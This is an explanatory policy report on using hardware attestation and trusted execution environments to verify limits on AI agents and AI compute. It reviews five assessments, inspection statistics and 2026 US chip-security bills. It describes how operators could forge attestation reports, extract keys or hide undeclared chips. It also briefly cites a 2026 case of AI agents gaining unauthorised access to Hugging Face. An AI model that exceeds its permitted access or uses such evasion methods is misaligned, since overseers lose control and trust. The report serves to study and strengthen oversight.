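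When a developer rents servers, its staff can't access the cloud company's building or hypervisor. The developer's main advantage is that it writes the software. An overseer should therefore ask whether the measurement covers everything that affects the limit, and whether anyone has matched the measurement to source code. The audits of WhatsApp's service, which found configuration files missing from the measurement, are more relevant to this case than any hardware attack. Jin and colleagues face a similar problem because the developer's agent enters the enclave without being measured. They recommend accepting only plain-text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

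A host has both kinds of access, so it could attempt any of the recorded attacks. The overseer depends on the secrecy of the attestation key, the integrity of the hardware's records and the freshness of memory, and researchers have broken each of these on at least one current product. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers have built defences against attacks on DDR5 memory.

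The largest AI companies often develop the model, build the agent and run the servers. An overseer could separate these roles by requiring a company to run its most sensitive agents on another company's servers. The developer would then lose physical access to the hardware, and the attestation evidence would be roughly as strong as it is for an ordinary cloud customer. This would fail if the two companies colluded, and it would require the developer to trust a competitor with its model's weights.

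### Attested and unattested limits

Nearly all limits on AI agents today are unattested. All four providers in Ansari's study offer filters, tool restrictions and ways to suspend a customer, and outsiders learn about them from documentation, contracts and audits. Attestation would give outsiders a reason, other than the company's word, to believe that a limit is in place. It wouldn't make a filter more accurate or an agent more obedient, so unattested limits can work just as well.

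Even imperfect attestation is good at catching mistakes. A company may accidentally release the wrong version of a model, mix up two sets of test results or leave a filter switched off after maintenance. Schnabl and colleagues say their system would prevent the first two. An honest company would not attack its own servers to hide an error, so the attestation report would reveal it. If filters are missing more often because of carelessness than fraud, attestation removes much of the risk, even when it cannot withstand any of the documented attacks.

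Attestation also makes deception harder to excuse. A company that only promises to run the filter can drop it by changing a setting, and later call that a mistake. If the company also has to produce attestation reports, it would need to extract a key or corrupt the hardware's records to hide the change, and a court would be unlikely to believe that was an accident.

KNOX's evidence also lasts, so it can be checked after an incident, when a company can usually choose which of its logs to show. Duddu and colleagues cite the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that with KNOX, outsiders could confirm whether an agent had permission to use the network and whether the system blocked its attempts. This holds only for agents that run under KNOX, and only if the host has not tampered with the hardware.

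The main danger is that people will infer more from a valid report than it proves. A customer who sees a cryptographic proof may stop asking how good the filter is, and a regulator may reduce inspections that would have found other problems. Jin and colleagues describe this as a risk of misplaced trust. An overseer could reduce this risk by publishing the filter's measured error rate next to each proof. For Llama Guard 3, users would then see that the filter ran and that it misses nearly half of the unsafe content in a standard test.

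Attestation is unnecessary for limits that someone other than the operator can enforce. A bank can refuse payments above a set amount without knowing what software the agent runs, and a cloud company can cap how many servers an agent rents. These limits hold even if the operator has broken its own TEE. Attestation is most useful for limits that only the operator's machines can apply, such as a filter on what a model writes.

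## Assessments of attestation for verifying AI compute

Limits on how much computing a company may do raise the same problem as limits on an agent, because the best records of what a chip has computed are on the operator's own machines. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and proposed treaties would license or stop training runs above some size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves. Attestation could provide an independent check. Five assessments from 2024 to 2026 consider this or closely related ideas, and all conclude that the technology needs more work first.

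### What an overseer would want attested

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. A regulator or treaty partner would want to know which workloads ran there, how much compute they used, which chips ran them and where those chips are.

Gloria Z describes a workload log in which the operator records the time, model, input and output of each piece of work, with hashes in place of private data. A TEE can provide evidence that approved software wrote the log.

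The amount of computing depends on four numbers. If n is the number of chips, f the most operations each can perform in a second, u the share of that speed they actually reach and t the time in seconds, the total is

C = n × f × u × t

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of full speed for 30 days, C is 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 35% of full speed, C would be 9.1 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The operator could avoid the extra duties by slightly understating the percentage of full speed, which only its own machines measure.

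NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them. James Petrie, who worked on two of the five assessments, has proposed spreading 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would use 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add protection against side channels, and notes that nobody has manufactured the design.

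An auditor can match the chip identifier in an attestation report against a list of declared chips. To check the location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time, the distance is at most

d = c × t / 2

An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the signer within 1,500 kilometres. That may rule out another continent but not a neighbouring country. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari rates the software version of this check as "near-term" and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have already demonstrated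 it on H100s.

The timing shows only the location of the device that holds the signing key. An owner who could copy the key to a computer in a permitted country could keep the chip itself anywhere.

### Machines that send no reports

A valid attestation report is evidence only about the machine that signed it. If an operator declares 10,000 machines and all of them pass, the auditor sees the same reports whether the operator has no other machines or 5,000 undeclared ones. The reports therefore don't help the auditor estimate how many undeclared machines exist.

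An operator could hide computing in a separate building, on an unlisted server in the declared data centre or, as Gloria Z warns, in an unmonitored virtual machine on a declared server. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed. An auditor would have to account for all but 0.3% of that capacity, the output of about 32 chips, to rule out a hidden total of 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

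Companies have allegedly hidden far more than that. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

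A chip registry would address part of this problem. It would give each advanced chip an identifier at the factory and record every later owner until somebody destroys the chip. An overseer could then subtract the chips it had located from the number made, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This would give the number of missing chips but not their locations. Ansari considers a registry practical in the near term because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023. But a registry could not cover a factory whose government refused to take part, or chips sold before the registry began.

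Training may also become easier to spread across small sites. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If larger models can be trained this way, an inspector who visits only the biggest data centres could miss a forbidden training run.

### How the five assessments reach their verdicts

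Ansari reviewed publications from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated the use of TEEs to attest workloads on AI chips "requires R&D", meaning plausible but lacking working prototypes. This seems too harsh for small jobs, since KNOX, the prototype for regulatory sandboxes, already produces this kind of attestation for an agent running on an H100. The rating is more reasonable for a training run on thousands of chips.

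Ansari cites an estimate that meters and other changes to the chips themselves would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough new chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It discusses the feasibility of four mechanisms, likely attacks on them and open research questions. The mechanisms are reports on AI workloads, checks on how chips are connected, location checks, and licences without which a chip will not run. Some may need only new firmware or drivers that use existing TEEs. Even so, O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering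 essential, possibly enough to resist state attackers.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether governments could verify various possible agreements today or after five years of serious effort. It concludes that they could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by assuming, for example, that training across many small sites would work almost as well as training in one place, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use the same technology. Their positive conclusion depends on governments paying for new verification hardware in data centres and for a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

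*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes an engineering design called flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", that would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a secure, open-source processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could count operations, sign records or block forbidden work. The designers were confident that some version was feasible but uncertain how secure it could be. They described an effort to build a demonstration for less than $5,000 a unit, though they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

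Gloria Z examines what an auditor could reuse from the private AI services that companies already sell. The analysis describes security flaws in TEEs as "numerous and fixable", but considers today's products too vulnerable for treaty verification. It finds no settled way to account for all of an operator's computing or to avoid trusting the vendors that certify the chips' keys.

| Assessment | Readiness | Physical tampering | Auditability and trust in the vendor |
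|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Attesting AI workloads needs more research | Tampering should leave evidence; perfect protection is unnecessary | Sabotage during design or manufacture is the more serious threat from a state |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Promising, with open research questions | Protection is essential, possibly against states | A concentrated supply chain makes chips easier to govern |
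| Harack and colleagues | Data-centre rules verifiable after five years of serious effort | Considers secure enclosures of different sizes | Both sides verify a shared data centre |
| Petrie and colleagues | Feasible in some form after several years of work | The enclosure disables the chip if someone breaks in | Open-source design; several parties approve updates |
| Gloria Z | A useful starting point, inadequate for a treaty today | Existing products are unacceptably vulnerable | Auditability is the biggest problem; hardware should be open |

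The assessments differ on whether it helps that so few companies make advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues think it does, because most of those companies are in countries allied with the United States and governments can regulate them. Gloria Z considers it a problem, because a rival government has little reason to trust evidence that depends on those companies. Both views are reasonable, since the concentration helps the United States impose a verification system but makes China less likely to believe the results.

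Open designs would make chips easier to trust, and Gloria Z notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain security chips with open designs. But an auditor would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design, either by getting access to the factory or by destroying sample chips to examine their circuits.

Some of the assessments also predate the cheap memory-bus attacks. The workshop and the flexHEG report both date from August 2024, a year earlier. Ansari wrote after the attacks, but the paper's examples of TEE flaws, such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, are older. This may explain why Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on software attacks and associates physical attacks with better-resourced groups, even though any AI company could afford an interposer.

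### Attesting many GPUs at once

Ansari says that GPU confidential computing does not yet support multi-GPU workloads, and concludes that TEEs suit small, single-GPU checks better than large training runs. The claim about multi-GPU support relies on an earlier flexHEG report and is out of date. It was true of the H100 server that Gu and colleagues examined in 2025, but the newer system in the 2026 Blackwell benchmarks also encrypts the links between GPUs.

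Attesting a whole training run takes more than encrypted links within one system. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, with eight per server, an auditor would have to check 10,000 GPU reports and 1,250 CPU reports, one per server. The auditor would also need evidence that these GPUs are connected to one another and working on the declared job. This matters because a genuine GPU report from one computer can be passed off as evidence about another, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

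O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections could also show which chips belong to a cluster. If each chip accepted data only from an approved group, an auditor could verify or limit the group's size. This would help establish how large a training run could be, provided the owner could not extract the keys that protect the connections.

At this scale, missing reports become routine. Suppose each server independently has a 99.9% chance of responding to a request. The chance that at least one of 1,250 fails to respond is

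P = 1 − 0.999^1,250 ≈ 71%

Servers sometimes miss attestation reports because of ordinary failures, so an auditor can't treat every missing report as cheating. But an operator could hide a diverted server among those failures. The agreement would need to specify how long a server may go without reporting and who may inspect it after that.

### An owner with the resources of a state

A government that owns the data centre has all the access that the laboratory attacks on Intel and AMD required, and it can practise on identical servers for as long as it likes. It may also know of unpublished flaws, and its guards could keep inspectors out.

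A state could go further than the published attacks by using specialised laboratories to edit a chip's circuits or read secrets with microscopic probes. It might also pressure a vendor, or alter the chips before they leave the factory. If a state might do any of this, an attestation report from a current Intel or AMD server is weak evidence of what software ran, unless someone independent has controlled access to the server since it was made.

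TEE.fail did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip, so NVIDIA's GPUs have a better public record in that respect. A state laboratory might still be able to extract one, though it might have to destroy the chip. The copied key could then be used to sign reports for a GPU that no longer existed, which an inspector could discover by asking to see the GPU.

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive. This is a good argument about attacks that must alter every chip, such as disabling a meter in each, but it does not hold for stolen keys, because a state may need only one key.

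### Why one copied key matters so much

Anyone with a copy of an attestation key can sign as many reports as the auditor requests, because the measurement, the version numbers and the auditor's random number are only data that they fill in before signing. How far the damage spreads depends on which key was copied.

| Copied key | What the holder could forge | How an auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|
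| One AMD chip's attestation key | Reports from that chip for one combination of firmware versions | The same chip seems to be in two places |
| The key of Intel's certifying enclave on one server | New attestation keys, and reports signed with them | Many reports trace back to one processor |
| A vendor's certification key | Reports from any chip, real or invented | Inspectors cannot find some of the chips |

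Suppose each of the 10,000 machines sends one report an hour, or 87.6 million a year in total. If the auditor learns that someone has copied a key and knows which chip it came from, that chip's 8,760 reports are in doubt. If the auditor doesn't know which chip, any of the 87.6 million could be false. A strict inventory limits the damage by letting each chip account for only one machine's share of the declared work, whereas without one, a single copied key could account for the work of a whole building.

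Gloria Z suggests involving more than one party in the keys, so that no single company can vouch for a chip. Another option is to derive each chip's key from tiny, unpredictable differences in its manufacture, so the vendor might not need to create it. Ansari notes that this technique needs more research. It also would not stop an owner from extracting the key later.

### Enclosures and replacement keys

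The flexHEG enclosure would address the memory-bus attacks by containing the AI chip's memory, so nobody could put an interposer between the chip and its memory without breaking in. If someone did break in, a sensor would wipe the secrets and blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The secure processor would sign its own evidence, so a key stolen from an Intel CPU could not be used to forge it. However, the secure processor could have flaws, as AMD's security processor did, and a false alarm could destroy a working AI chip.

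Ansari recommends a more modest goal, tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach. A government could still break into its own chips, but the break-in should leave traces that an inspector can find. Tamper evidence is probably easier to achieve, but someone has to look for the traces, and the breach may have served its purpose by the time they do.

Either type of enclosure has to be in place before the owner receives the hardware, because an owner who extracts a key before the hardware is sealed will pass every later inspection. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all the parties to monitor the supply chain through measures such as random inspections.

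Regular key replacement would make a stolen key less useful. On AMD's chips, a firmware update already has this effect, and a thief who copied only the old key has to attack the chip again. (A thief who copied the chip's underlying secret could calculate the new key as well.) Under the flexHEG proposal, a chip could stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so. If each new theft carried a 10% risk of discovery, an operator that repeated it eight times in two years would get caught with a probability of

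P = 1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

The 10% figure is only an illustration. Replacing keys helps most when seals and inspections make it risky to steal each new key, and helps little if the operator can repeat the theft in private.

### What 300 inspections can find

Inspectors don't need to open every machine to deter large-scale tampering. Suppose an operator has visibly tampered with 100 of its 10,000 machines, and inspectors open 300 at random. Each machine they choose has about a 99% chance of being clean, so the probability of finding at least one that is not is

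P = 1 − (1 − 100 / 10,000)^300 ≈ 95%

The exact figure is 95.3%, because inspectors would not open the same machine twice. The calculation assumes that the list of 10,000 is complete and that the operator can't predict which machines inspectors will choose or repair a machine before they reach it. It also assumes that every altered machine still shows signs of tampering and inspectors always recognise them. The result changes a great deal if these assumptions fail or if the operator needs fewer machines.

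| Situation | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 altered machines, inspectors always recognise the signs | 95% |
| 100 altered machines, inspectors recognise the signs half the time | 78% |
| 10 altered machines, inspectors always recognise the signs | 26% |
| 1 altered machine, inspectors always recognise the signs | 3% |
| 100 machines altered in the past, with nothing left to see | 0% |

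Inspections are likely to find cheating that needs many devices in place at once, such as interposers in hundreds of servers, but unlikely to find the theft of a single key. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered machine among 10,000, inspectors would have to open 9,500. If the operator had already extracted the key and removed the device used to do it, opening all 10,000 would reveal the theft only if it had broken a seal.

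Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari cites other researchers who consider the most demanding inspections not yet feasible. These would include short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

### Evidence that does not depend on the chip's signature

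An operator cannot use a copied key to falsify a power meter that the auditor installed. Power use is most informative about undeclared sites. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. Ansari also says that infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared data centres. Harack and colleagues say that governments can monitor one another's investments in chips and power supply without anyone's cooperation.

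Power readings are less useful for finding a small amount of hidden work inside a declared data centre. If each GPU draws 700 watts, 100 hidden GPUs use 70 kilowatts, which is 1% of the 7 megawatts used by 10,000 declared ones. Ordinary changes in demand could easily conceal that difference. If the operator runs forbidden work on declared chips that were supposed to be busy anyway, total power use may not change. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

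Software can also classify work by its pattern of power, network and memory use. In one dataset, such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of them secret training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both secret and ordinary jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs along with about 50 ordinary jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. An inspector could use the flags to decide where to look, but they would not prove a violation.

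Recomputation checks the work more directly. In a scheme that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks some of it at random. The operator must then show that it had already logged that work, and someone reruns the work to see whether the result matches. Harack and colleagues' jointly verified data centre would be a suitable place for this, because neither side would have to trust the other's servers with its secrets. Recomputation can expose a false entry in the log, but it can't find work that never passed through the gateway.

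An auditor could also test what a GPU is holding in its memory by asking for a quick calculation that needs a model's weights. A GPU that doesn't have them loaded will answer too late. For example, if the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the GPU reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second, reading them all takes about 0.02 seconds. Fetching them from elsewhere at 60 gigabytes a second would take more than a second. The test leaves the operator less spare memory for a hidden model, though the operator could still use the GPU for other work between tests.

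### Chip verification laws in December 2026

The United States was close to requiring some form of check on exported AI chips, but had not made it law by 4 December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks's office website, reported that the bill would probably go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

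On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measure and two other chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress might release the text within days. A year earlier, lawmakers had kept a different chip bill out of the defence package shortly before its release, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), so the measure was likely but not certain to be included.

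The committee's version would not necessarily require anything on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, so it could verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, "company attestations" and location signals from the chip as options. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, which is much weaker than a signed report from hardware.

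The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

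Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, because the 95% in the inspection example depends on surprise. The Commerce Department could address this by requiring unannounced visits when it writes the detailed rules.

The bill also has a narrow purpose. It would help to find chips that have left their approved destination, and therefore some undeclared machines, but it would not establish what the chips are computing or apply to an American company's data centre in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause in the 2025 text that rules out reading the law as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

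On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for audits by the US government. A rival government would have little reason to accept these records as neutral evidence, because an American vendor controls the software.

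International rules are further away. In April 2026, Ansari described the proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and most depend on meters and other chip features that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.
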